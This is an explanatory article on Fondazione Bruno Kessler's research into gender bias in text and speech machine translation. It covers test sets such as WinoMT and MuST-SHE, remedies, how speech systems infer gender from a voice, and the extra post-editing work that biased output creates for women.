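# Gender Bias in Machine Translation: The Research of Fondazione Bruno Kessler

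## What is gender bias in machine translation, and how does the FBK group explain it?

The English sentence "The professor helped the kid" does not indicate either person's gender. Someone translating it into Spanish has to choose between *profesor* and *profesora* for the professor, and between *niño* and *niña* for the child. In Italian, even talking about oneself can require this choice. "I have been" is *sono stato* when a man says it and *sono stata* when a woman does. FBK's *Gender bias and human language technology* (2021) gives this as an example of translation software using the masculine form when the speaker is a woman.

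Machine translation is the automatic translation of written text between languages. "Gender bias" covers several faults in how it handles words for people. Systems tend to use masculine forms when the source gives no gender, which is known as the masculine default. They also assign gender by stereotype, translating engineers as men and nurses as women, and sometimes get the gender wrong even when the source states it. Researchers described errors of this kind in English–German translation as early as 2004. The subject drew wider attention in 2014, after the historian of science Londa Schiebinger ran an interview with herself through a commercial system and found "he" where the text should have had "she". She raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts at a Harvard workshop, and after about twenty minutes they said they could fix it.

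How much gender information a translator has to add depends on the language pair. In their 2021 survey, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues sort languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish mark gender only in a few words like "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms agree with it.

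Turkish speakers can say that anybody is a good friend with the same sentence, *O iyi bir arkadaş*. English speakers choose between "he" and "she" but change nothing else. Spanish speakers choose between *Él es un buen amigo* and *Ella es una buena amiga*, where every word but the verb changes. So a system that translates from Turkish into English has to choose a pronoun, and one that translates from English into Spanish has to choose several gendered endings, often when the source doesn't indicate gender. Human translators guess too. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the cook a man or a woman.

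### The group in Trento

The machine translation group at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy, began studying gender bias in 2019. In June of that year, Beatrice Savoldi started an internship there to build a test set for gender bias, according to FBK's *Curriculum Vitae of Luisa Bentivogli*. Savoldi and Marco Gaido then worked on the subject as doctoral students with the senior researchers Luisa Bentivogli, Matteo Negri and Marco Turchi. Bentivogli now heads the group, which belongs to FBK's Digital Industry center and had about a dozen researchers and students in late 2025. Savoldi, Gaido and Negri are still active in the group, but Turchi is not listed as an author on its own papers after 2022. Dennis Fucci and Andrea Piergentili completed doctorates with the group in October 2025 and April 2026, both on gender in translation or speech technology, according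 to FBK's list of graduates. An Amazon Research Award supported part of the work from 2022. Regular collaborators elsewhere include Eva Vanmassenhove at Tilburg University, Jasmijn Bastings at Google DeepMind, and Joke Daems and Janiça Hackenbuchner at Ghent University. The group has run a yearly workshop on gender-inclusive translation with several of them since 2023. Savoldi and Bentivogli were among the six organisers of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), and FBK was one of its sponsors.

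### What counts as bias, and who gets hurt

Savoldi and colleagues call a translation model biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favor of others", a definition they borrow from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about computer systems in the 1990s. They wanted a definition that concerned people, whereas computer scientists often use "bias" for any gap between a system's output and some expected value. Because the discrimination must be unfair, a statistic alone cannot settle whether a model is biased. A language model may tend to use the masculine for "fighter", but this is a bias only if someone is worse off because of it. Anyone who alleges bias therefore has to identify the harm and the people who suffer it.

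The survey distinguishes two kinds of harm, following the AI scholar Kate Crawford. One is representational harm, which makes a group less visible or portrays it through stereotypes. Women become less visible when the system refers to them with masculine forms, and non-binary people are left out if it produces only masculine and feminine forms. Stereotyping can occur even when a translation contains many feminine forms. For example, an Italian or Spanish translation may use feminine forms for teachers but masculine forms for lecturers, which a count of feminine words would miss.

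Allocational harm means giving a group fewer resources or a worse service. Savoldi and colleagues argue that representational harm can turn directly into allocational harm, because a translation system is itself a resource. A woman who uses one to translate her own biography has to find and correct the masculine forms, which is work a man doesn't have to do. In 2021 this claim rested mostly on argument, but Savoldi, Papi and colleagues tested it in *What the Harm?* (2024) by having people correct translations.

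### Where the bias comes from

Savoldi and colleagues separate three sources of gender bias in machine translation. They think the common explanation, that the software copies skewed training data, is too vague to be useful.

Pre-existing bias is already in society before any engineer starts work. Developers have long trained translation systems on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches in which women spoke only 30% of the sentences, a figure that reflects who gets elected. The wording of texts is lopsided too. The linguist Susanne Romaine searched a body of English text and found 155 cases of "woman doctor", "lady doctor" or "female doctor", compared with 14 of "male doctor". Writers evidently assume a doctor is a man unless they specify otherwise, and an equal number of male and female speakers would not change that.

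Technical bias comes from how engineers build, train and test a system. One example is beam search, the usual procedure for choosing the words of a translation, which can turn a moderate imbalance in the data into a nearly total one in the output. The software keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step, then outputs the one with the highest total probability. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, with everything else equal. Choosing at random according to those odds would produce "she" in about four translations out of ten, but beam search produces "he" every time.

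Prates and colleagues (2018) wrote simple sentences in twelve genderless languages about roughly a thousand jobs, translated them into English, and compared the share of "she" in the translations with the real share of women in 22 areas of work. The translations used "she" less often than the employment figures alone would predict. This suggests that the software does more than reflect existing differences in employment, although the study could not show which part of the software was responsible.

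Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its makers did not plan for. The survey's example is Google Translate, which for years gave only the masculine *professore* as the Italian translation of "professor". Users' expectations changed, and in 2018 Google began to show *professoressa* and *professore* side by side. This is the weakest of the three categories, because one could just as well say that the old output was always biased and people only later objected. Savoldi and colleagues place the three sources of bias on a continuum, and their evidence for the social and technical sources is much stronger.

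### Two kinds of test sentence

Ordinary quality scores barely reflect gender bias. BLEU, the standard score, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, so a wrong gender ending lowers the score no more than any other small error. If the test text is mostly masculine, defaulting to the masculine even raises a system's score. Researchers have therefore built special test sets to measure gender bias.

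The best-known test set is WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues released in 2019. Each of its 3,888 English sentences has two people identified by their jobs and a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The lawyer yelled at the hairdresser because he did a bad job." A second version uses "she" instead. A program translates the sentences into a language such as Italian and checks whether the hairdresser has the right gender. Separate subsets contain equal numbers of pairings that match stereotypes and pairings that contradict them, so comparing the scores also shows whether a system relies on stereotypes. Stanovsky and colleagues found that some systems made a baker masculine even when a later "she" referred to the baker. When they wrote "the pretty baker", the systems' translations shifted towards the feminine.

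People seldom use sentences like those in WinoMT, and a developer can train a system to do well on this one pattern without improving it anywhere else. A good score therefore proves little, although a bad score is still evidence of bias. The sentences are also more ambiguous than intended, because a reader can sometimes take the pronoun to refer to the other person.

Natural test sets, such as the group's own MuST-SHE, which draws on TED talks, have the opposite problem. They measure how well a system handles the variety of real speech and whether it serves women as well as men, but they treat all gender-marked words alike. A system loses the same point for an error on "born" as for one on "surgeon", so the score cannot show whether stereotypes played a part. Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test set as well as the others, and they advise treating every such score as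 a proxy for what one wants to know.

### Remedies in 2021

The survey reviews two kinds of remedy. Some researchers change the translation model. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2018) put an M or F tag before every source sentence, in both training and use, to mark the speaker's gender. The model can then render "I'm happy" in French as *heureux* for a man and *heureuse* for a woman. Quality improved most on sentences spoken by women, which also means that the untagged system had worked less well for women. However, somebody has to supply the tag, and guessing it from a first name reintroduces bias. When other researchers tagged single words, the model tended to apply a tag meant for one person to everyone else in the sentence.

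Other methods correct the model's output and leave the model unchanged. Saunders and Byrne (2020) let the system translate as usual. A separate program then lists all possible endings for each gender-marked word, producing a network of alternative sentences. A second translation model scores these sentences, and the best-scoring one becomes the final output. This second model had extra training on a small set of sentences with equal numbers of men and women. It translates less well in general, so it only does the scoring.

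The method raised accuracy on WinoMT, but the extra training sentences all followed the pattern "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", which is fairly close to what WinoMT tests. Each new language pair needs new sentences, and writing balanced pairs of complicated, real-life sentences takes far more work.

After reviewing these and half a dozen other approaches, Savoldi and colleagues conclude that there is "no conclusive state-of-the-art method". This was partly because each method addressed only one part of the problem, such as the speaker's gender or stereotyped jobs, and partly because nobody could tell which method was best. The studies used different languages and test sets, and nobody had combined the methods in one system or compared them all directly.

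The survey ends with four directions for research. Researchers should examine models with tools that show which cues a model relies on when it picks a gender. They should study speech and images as well as written text, without equating a voice or a face with a gender. They should stop treating gender as a choice between two forms. And they should study how biased translation affects the people who use it, since nearly all the evidence so far comes from the laboratory.

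### Has the verdict held?

Four years later, in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) examined whether the engineers Schiebinger discussed had fixed the problem. They searched the main archive of research papers on language technology, found 308 candidates published between 2014 and 2024, and kept the 133 that dealt with gender in the translation of words for people. Of these, 51 proposed a remedy, but no remedy had emerged as the best.

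The counts also show how far the field had followed the advice of 2021. It had hardly moved on speech and images. Of the 133 papers, 123 dealt only with written text and seven with speech, and six of those seven came from the FBK group. Gender was still binary in 105 papers, though work beyond the binary had grown in recent years. Only 40 papers involved people in the evaluation. In 27 of them, people checked translations, often as expert linguists, while twelve surveyed people whom the technology might affect. Most papers (118) worked with single sentences, although the clue to a person's gender often appears a sentence or two earlier.

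The review is a useful summary but a poor independent check, because Savoldi and Bentivogli also wrote the survey, and the gaps the review identifies closely match the agenda the survey had set. The review also did not test the remedies against each other. There was still "no clear winner" in 2025 largely because nobody had compared them directly.

Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues also go further than the survey, arguing that a single technical fix is unlikely because people disagree on what an unbiased translation would be. This is convincing for sentences that leave gender open, where users may reasonably want different things. Google's solution of showing both the feminine and masculine forms works for "professor", but a realistic sentence with several people can have more than ten possible versions, and even those leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

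The argument is weaker when the source states the gender, because there is then a right answer that a better system might find. The review gives the example of an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting to be a sexy dancer. Translating it into German in August 2024, DeepL and Google Translate turned the dancer into a woman, while ChatGPT and Gemini got the gender right. One sentence is very little evidence, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may be solving this half of the problem without any special remedy.

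*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) examines this question. The team works at Tilburg University, outside the FBK group, but Vanmassenhove is an author of both this study and the 2025 review. Older translation systems have one part that reads the source (the encoder) and another that writes the translation (the decoder). Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning that a single network continues the text it receives and translates when prompted to.

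The team compared how three such models, each with seven billion parameters, translate from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase with added instruction tuning, which trains the model to carry out requests, here mostly related to translation. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the added training.

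Plain accuracy on WinoMT can overstate how well a model handles gender, because a model that always chose the masculine would get every "he" sentence right. Manna and colleagues therefore also measured minimal pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions of a sentence right, such as translating the librarian as *il bibliotecario* with "he" and as *la bibliotecaria* with "she". An always-masculine model would score zero on this measure. They also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and counted which gender the model produced without a gender cue. The last row of the table gives results for mBART, an older encoder-decoder system, for comparison.

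| Model | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine forms with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not reported |

The newer design did not help by itself, since the best of the three models only roughly matches mBART on minimal pairs. More training on translation did not help either. Instruction tuning did help, more than doubling accuracy on feminine forms and cutting the masculine default by ten points. Part of this improvement was a shift from masculine to feminine forms, because accuracy on masculine forms fell by more than five points at the same step. TowerInstruct still failed on nearly two-thirds of the pairs. Some of those failures may be measurement errors, because the measuring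 program could not detect any gender in 9% to 13% of the translations and marked them all wrong.

The team then looked inside the models, much as the 2021 survey had recommended. They measured how much attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it produces the next one, went to the pronoun "she" while the model was writing the job title. In the part of the network that responded most, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the rise came with TowerBase, but the translations improved only with TowerInstruct. Perhaps the model learned to find the cue during translation training and to use it during instruction tuning. The team acknowledges that attention weights show only a correlation, and nobody yet knows which part of instruction tuning improved the translations.

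The 2021 conclusion therefore holds in this test, with two qualifications. The largest improvement came from a general training method that was not designed to reduce gender bias, whereas the survey had recommended looking elsewhere. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the far larger ones that most people now use. The evidence on newer systems is thinner but points the same way. *ConGA* (2026), an English–Italian study with its own scheme for marking gender in both languages, found the masculine default in translations by large language models. Manna and colleagues also show two sentences that ChatGPT translated in September 2025, with a male housekeeper as *la governante* and a female farmer as *il contadino*. They chose these two examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such translations occur.

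Larger models may well do better on sentences of that kind, where a careful reading of the pronoun is enough. But the "they" sentences contain no gender cue, so even if a model split its answers evenly between masculine and feminine, each answer would still be a guess.

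## Can a speech translation system use the speaker's voice to choose the right gender?

To translate "I was born in Mumbai" into Italian, a system has to choose *nata* for a woman or *nato* for a man. The text doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but a recording includes their voice, which usually gives a clue.

Whether a system can use the speaker's voice depends on its design. A cascade system transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, so the part that picks the gender ending never receives the voice. A direct system translates the audio without a transcript, and could in principle use the voice. In 2020 cascade systems still translated better overall, partly because developers could train them on far more data. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues built the MuST-SHE test set in *Gender in Danger?* (2020) to find out whether direct systems at least handled gender better.

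### How MuST-SHE works

The team started from MuST-C, a large collection of TED talks with audio, English transcripts and human translations. They searched it for patterns of gender agreement, using lists of adjectives and more than 1,000 occupations, and checked the results by hand. They kept 1,062 English–Italian and 1,074 English–French examples from 273 speakers, with masculine and feminine forms in roughly equal numbers. Each example includes the audio, its transcript and its translation. A Spanish section followed the same year.

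In Category 1, speakers talk about themselves and only the voice gives a clue to their gender, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". In Category 2, other words in the sentence indicate the gender. When a man says "She'd get together with two of her dearest friends, these older women", the word "women" shows that "friends" should be translated as *amiche*, not *amici*. The speaker and the person described differ in gender in about half of the Category 2 examples, so a system that applied the speaker's gender to everyone would get those examples wrong.

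Every example has two reference translations. The correct one for the woman from Mumbai is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*, and the deliberately wrong one is *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. Only the gender endings differ, so comparing a system's output with both references isolates how it handles gender.

BLEU against the correct reference alone can hide gender errors, because only about 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 words in the test set carry an annotated gender ending. When the team told its English–Italian cascade system each speaker's gender, the score against the wrong references fell from 22.4 to 20.9, so the system was producing fewer wrong endings. The score against the correct references didn't show this improvement, falling from 24.1 to 23.8.

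Bentivogli and colleagues also counted how many of the annotated words matched each reference. Later that year, *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) turned such counts into the two measures the group has used since. Term coverage is the share of annotated words that a system produces in either gender. Gender accuracy is the share of the words produced that have the correct gender.

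Coverage is often only 50% to 65%, so gender accuracy leaves out a good part of the output. Gaido and colleagues inspected translations of 100 sentences and found that about a third of the uncovered cases were mistranslations. The rest were acceptable translations that used a synonym or avoided a gender ending, but the measure does not count them. For example, the systems wrote *mi paralizzò* ("it paralysed me") where the reference had *paralizzata*.

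### The first comparison

Bentivogli and colleagues tested a direct system, a cascade system, and a cascade system with a speaker gender tag like the one Vanmassenhove and colleagues used in 2018. The table shows English–Italian results for women talking about themselves. The last two columns are calculated from the published table. Coverage is the sum of the correct and wrong shares, and accuracy is the correct share divided by coverage.

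| System | Correct form | Wrong form | Term coverage (calculated) | Gender accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 15.9% | 34.5% | about 50% | about 32% |
| Direct | 26.7% | 27.2% | about 54% | about 50% |
| Cascade with gender tag | 43.0% | 10.4% | about 53% | about 81% |

The results for men show that the direct system was not guessing, even though its accuracy for women was 50%. By the same calculation, it used masculine forms for about 87% of the words men said about themselves and 50% of the words women did. The cascade system used them for 77% and 68%. That smaller difference must come from what men and women talked about, since the cascade's translator had no access to the voice. The French results follow the same pattern. So the direct system used the voice, but much less effectively than the cascade system used a plain label.

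In Category 2 the direct system did worst on feminine forms, which Bentivogli and colleagues attribute to its smaller training set. The tag also seemed to do slight harm there, as correct feminine forms fell from 48.9% to 46.9% in Italian and from 56.3% to 54.2% in French. The team attributes this to the speaker's gender being irrelevant in these sentences and misleading in half of them. That is plausible, but the wrong forms also became slightly rarer. Most of the loss was in coverage, while gender accuracy, calculated as before, hardly moved, going from 75.7% to 75.2% in Italian and from 78.3% to 78.5% in French.

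### Telling the system who is speaking

Direct systems that translated better overall did not choose gender more accurately. Gaido and colleagues built a much stronger direct system by training it partly to imitate a text translation model. The text model got only 16% of Italian feminine forms right in Category 1, and the direct system seems to have picked up the same bias. It got 34% of feminine forms right, compared with about 50% for the weaker system from earlier that year.

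The researchers then gave the system the speaker's gender. They labelled the 2,294 speakers in MuST-C by the pronouns in their TED profiles, and compared a single model that received a gender tag with the audio to a pair of specialised models, one trained further on women's talks and the other on men's. The specialised pair did far better. Overall gender accuracy rose from 56% to 87% in Italian and from 56% to 86% in French, while BLEU stayed about the same. The best single model reached 67% in Italian and 70% in French.

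Running two models is cumbersome, and training them requires recordings with gender labels. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, found a way to leave the speech translation model as it was and intervene only while it translates. Their idea was that the decoder has picked up a general sense of which Italian or Spanish words tend to follow each other. This "internal language model" leans masculine because its training data does. The method subtracts some of its influence and adds that of an external language model, which has learned from sentences in the right gender. For audio *x*, the system looks for the translation *y* with the highest value of

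log P(*y* | *x*) − β₁ log P_internal(*y*) + β₂ log P_external(*y*)

The first term is the ordinary speech translation score. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much to remove and how much to add. If they are too large, the system produces fluent text that strays from the recording, so the team tuned them for both gender accuracy and BLEU. The external models need only text, which is easy to collect. The team searched web pages for first-person sentences such as *Soy nueva en esta zona* ("I am new to this area", said by a woman).

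Feminine accuracy rose by 25 to 31 points, from about 46–52% to 75–79% across Spanish, French and Italian. That roughly matches the specialised models, which the team rebuilt for comparison. Masculine accuracy also rose, by 8 to 12 points. Translation became about 40% slower, although the team had not optimised the code.

### The objection to using the voice

Voice is an unreliable guide to gender for some people. A system may treat a transgender woman's voice as male, and it may also misgender children and people with vocal impairments. The approach also faces an objection in principle, because inferring gender from sound treats gender as a physical property. The FBK group has raised both points repeatedly since 2020, including in papers that show how well a system can use the voice.

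The group's answer is that speakers should decide which gender the system uses. Gaido and colleagues' labels record how speakers describe themselves, and both remedies take the speaker's stated gender as an input. This works only if the stated gender can override the voice, so the group tested systems with stated genders that didn't match the voice. When Gaido and colleagues asked the specialised models for masculine forms with a woman's voice, the models produced them 94% of the time. But when they asked for feminine forms with a man's voice, accuracy was only 65% in Italian and 60% in French, compared with about 80% for women's voices. They concluded that these models rely only on the stated gender, which is too strong given the results for men's voices.

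Fucci and colleagues found something similar with their method. For a man's voice and a feminine target, accuracy rose from 26% to 58%, which still left about four words in ten wrong. Both tests were also simulations. MuST-SHE has no speakers whose voices conflict with their gender in this way, so these studies did not measure how well the systems would work for them.

Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to offer both options in *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems*. They started with a direct system trained on some 75,000 hours of speech paired with machine translations. It got only 9–10% of feminine forms right in Category 1. They then had GPT-4 rewrite the translations of 2 million utterances in masculine and feminine versions, and trained the system further on these. Using the voice alone, its accuracy on feminine forms rose to 87%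 in Spanish and 85% in Italian. A second version lets users choose masculine forms, feminine forms or an automatic mode that goes by the voice. The automatic mode was slightly less accurate on feminine forms than the first version, by about 4 to 6 points.

Letting speakers choose which gender the translation uses for them is the better policy where possible, as with a lecture or a user's own account, but systems must also handle unknown speakers. For them, a system that ignores the voice defaults to masculine forms and misgenders most women, while one that follows the voice misgenders a smaller group who may already face this often. All these systems also offer only two genders.

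### What the system picks up from a voice

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) investigated how direct systems get gender from a recording, using two kinds of model, the Transformer and a more recent variant, the Conformer. The researchers chose models whose only translation training data was MuST-C, so that they could count what it contained. On words that speakers used about themselves, the Transformer got 77–81% of feminine forms right, depending on the language, and the Conformer only 39–50%. For masculine forms, the Transformer got 91–94% right and the Conformer 73–77%.

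The first experiment tested the common idea that a model repeats whichever form of a word it saw more often in training. On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the occurrences of the words in question in the training data. But most of the feminine words the Transformer produced had been more common there in their masculine form, including 173 of the 197 it produced in Spanish.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the words were more common in the masculine, so almost any feminine choice would go against the data. In the same table, the Transformer chose the feminine for 44% of the Spanish words that were mostly masculine in training and 52% of those that were mostly feminine. How often a particular word appeared in each gender therefore seems to have little effect on the choice, though the second group has only 46 words.

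Next, the team cut the decoder off from the audio by replacing the encoder's output with zeros. This gave an estimate of the internal language model that Fucci and colleagues had tried to counteract in 2023. Without audio, the Transformer's decoder gave the masculine form an average probability of 74–81% relative to the feminine, which exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Restoring the audio often reversed this preference. In one example, the decoder alone gave the masculine *diventato* ("become") a probability of 85%, but the full model gave the feminine *diventata* 99%.

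The Conformers' decoders were less biased than the Transformer's, at 63–64%, yet these models chose the wrong gender for more women. They made less use of the audio, so their final choices followed the decoder's preferences more closely, with correlations of 0.62–0.65 compared with 0.38–0.47 for the Transformer.

In the third experiment, Conti and colleagues looked for the parts of the audio that most influenced the model's choice of gender. They used a method they had introduced in *The Unheard Alternative* (2025). They divided each spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other, into regions, altered these at random many times, and measured how each change shifted the odds between the feminine and masculine forms. They then masked the most influential regions, up to 20% of the picture, to see whether the model would switch gender. The Transformer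 switched in 37–47% of cases, and the team based its main conclusions on those cases.

In those cases, "I" was the most influential word 36–46% of the time, and either "I" or a related word such as "my" or "I'm" ranked first 43–54% of the time. The Transformer apparently links a word like "become" to the "I" it refers to, and takes the gender from how the speaker pronounced "I". Text systems use "he" and "she" in a similar way, but a written "I" doesn't indicate gender. In the Conformers, first-person words ranked first in only 15–20% of the cases, which may be one reason for the Conformers' lower accuracy.

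The other finding is that the most influential frequencies were higher than the pitch range, between 350 and 2,500 Hz. This is the range of the formants, resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and also differ on average between men and women. The group's earlier papers had assumed that pitch was the main cue. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every successful masking included part of the pitch range, but changing the pitch alone would not hide a speaker's gender from such a system.

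These explanations cover less than half of the words, and a larger share of the feminine forms than of the masculine ones. Masking changed 52–67% of the Transformer's feminine choices but only 19–25% of its masculine ones, which fits the idea that the masculine is a default that needs no evidence from the voice. The findings about "I" and the formants therefore mainly explain how the model arrives at feminine forms. Both kinds of model were trained on a few hundred hours of TED talks, the same source as the test, so other systems may work differently.

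### Newer systems

Many newer systems instead join a ready-made speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into a form the text model can use. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared two such systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, with an older direct system. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the speaker's gender from the numbers each system passes to its decoder. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian for Category 1. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

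| System | Probe score (out of 100) | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older direct system | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |

The systems that translate better overall do worse with female speakers. The adapter seems to be largely responsible, because in ZeroSwot the probe scored 89.6 just before it and 61.4 just after. An adapter makes speech resemble text, which carries no information about the speaker's voice. The team also reports a nearly perfect correlation between probe scores and gender accuracy, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only three systems.

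Some large speech models (large language models with audio input) can recognise a speaker's gender. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), Qwen3-Omni identified it correctly in 98% of 180 recordings and OmniVinci in 78%, while LFM2-Audio did no better than chance.

Even a model that can recognise a speaker's gender when asked may not be relying on the voice alone. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics and had a male and a female synthetic voice read each one. They then asked five models, including GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5, for the speaker's gender. The topic influenced the answers of all five, and the worst model was wrong 90% of the time when topic and voice clashed, compared with 2% when they agreed. Those models are no longer the newest, and stating a speaker's gender is a different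 task from choosing a gendered ending in Italian. But a translation system with the same weakness would tend to use the wrong gender for women who least fit the stereotypes.

Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, used MuST-SHE to test a large speech model as a judge of translations. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni the recording and asked it to score the correct and wrong versions. It mostly gave both the same score. A probe could read the speaker's gender from the model's internal states with high accuracy, but the model did not use this information when scoring.

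*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), led by FBK's Sara Papi, is the most extensive comparison of large speech models as translators. It tested six of them against 16 cascade and direct systems. For most systems, overall translation quality differed little between male and female speakers. A spoken version of WinoMT showed larger gaps, which in cascades depended mainly on the language model that did the translating. But a wrong gender ending barely changes an overall quality score, and WinoMT's sentences indicate gender through their words rather than the speaker's voice. Neither test shows whether a large speech model would use *nata* or *nato* for the woman from Mumbai.

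## What does biased translation cost the people who use it?

Test sets such as MuST-SHE count wrong gender endings but don't measure how those endings affect the person who needs the translation. In a 2021 survey, the FBK group argued that wrong endings make extra work for women. In *What the Harm?*, the group and Ana Guerberof Arenas of the University of Groningen measured that work.

In April 2024, the team searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, to see whether anyone had already measured how biased translation affects users. They found 105 papers on gender in machine translation, but only 24 involved people in measuring bias. In 18 of those, people (often expert linguists) checked translations, which helps to evaluate a system but doesn't show how it affects its users. Five surveyed people whom the technology might affect, and all five surveys were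 about language beyond masculine and feminine forms. One let affected communities lead the research. As far as the team knew, nobody had measured the effect on users in an experiment.

### Correcting every sentence twice

The team asked 88 people to correct translations by Google Translate, a task called post-editing. For each sample of 250 sentences, participants produced a feminine and a masculine version of every translation.

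Two of the samples came from MT-GenEval, a test set based on Wikipedia biographies. In the first, the English doesn't specify the person's gender ("Hatoyama worked as assistant professor"). In the second, it does, and each sentence has a "she" and a "he" version, both of which were translated with Google Translate. The third sample came from MuST-SHE and consists of speakers talking about themselves, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself". The team used all three samples for Italian, but only biographies that don't specify gender for Spanish and German.

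The participants were 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high school students with good English. Each corrected about 15 sentences into the feminine and about 15 into the masculine, and nobody saw the same translation twice. The order varied so that practice and tiredness would affect both sets equally. Participants did not know the purpose of the study. They were told to fix only essential errors and make sure the people mentioned had the specified gender.

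The table shows the total time for 250 sentences in hours and minutes, and the HTER, which is roughly the number of edits per hundred words.

| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, MuST-SHE | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 / 58 |
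| Italian, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
| Spanish, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 / 93 |
| German, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, gender open (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 / 64 |

On average, the feminine versions took about 2.2 times as long as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. Every difference in time and HTER was statistically significant. The published table lists the German masculine HTER as 5.47, but its average and percentages are consistent only with 2.54.

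Most of the gap exists because more sentences needed changes in the feminine than in the masculine. A changed sentence took less time in the feminine, about 40 seconds compared with 64, and this holds in every row of the table. Presumably a gender ending is quicker to fix than the other errors that made people change a masculine sentence.

The times overstate the difference for a real user, because the team counted zero seconds for any sentence that needed no correction. A user would still have to read and check those sentences, which averaged 186 in the masculine versions and 29 in the feminine. If checking each one takes ten seconds, the feminine versions would have taken about 1.5 times as long as the masculine ones instead of 2.2 times.

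### Why the gap varies

The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender, because Google Translate could then follow words like "she". Feminine versions still took 36% longer and needed 58% more edits, so the system was missing some of these cues. Where the biographies left gender open, feminine versions in Italian took professionals 178% longer and needed 202% more edits. The gap for the MuST-SHE sentences fell in between. They have fewer gendered words than those biographies, and fewer of those words are job titles, which are especially prone to bias.

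In absolute terms, the students' results hardly differ from the professionals' on the same kind of sentence. The feminine versions took students 99 extra minutes and professionals 101, and the HTER gaps were 11.4 and 11.0. The students' results look the most extreme when expressed as ratios, with feminine versions requiring more than four times the time and seven times the edits.

The ratios differ because the students corrected gender and little else, while the professionals also improved clumsy phrasing. In a sentence about a film professor "overseeing students' thesis films", for example, the professionals replaced the awkward *supervisionando* and the students kept it. A translation needs such edits whatever the person's gender, so they add to both totals and shrink the ratio. The students' figures therefore isolate the effect of gender better, but they don't show that bias made more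 extra work for the students.

The team also had two groups of professionals correct the Italian translations of the same 125 sentences. Volunteers from the European Commission took 46 minutes longer on the feminine versions than on the masculine ones, and paid translators took 41 minutes longer. The difference evidently didn't depend on which professionals did the work.

### Who pays for the corrections?

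Someone who hires a translator to correct the output may pay more because of the bias. *What the Harm?* estimates this extra cost from the three Italian samples that professionals corrected, which average 5,629 English words. The team assumed a full translation rate of €0.09 per word and that translators receive only part of that rate for post-editing.

Under one common scheme, the share of the full rate that translators earn depends on the amount of editing, measured by HTER. They earn 35%, or €0.0315 per word, for an HTER of up to 10, and 40%, or €0.036, for an HTER between 10 and 20. The masculine versions averaged 4.60 and the feminine ones 10.92, so the masculine text costs €177.30 and the feminine text €202.63.

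This difference of about €25 depends on the price increase at 10, because the feminine average is barely above that threshold. Two of the three samples, at 8.17 and 8.07, are below it. If each sample were priced separately, those two would cost the same in either gender, and only the sample that leaves gender open would cost more in the feminine, by about €19.

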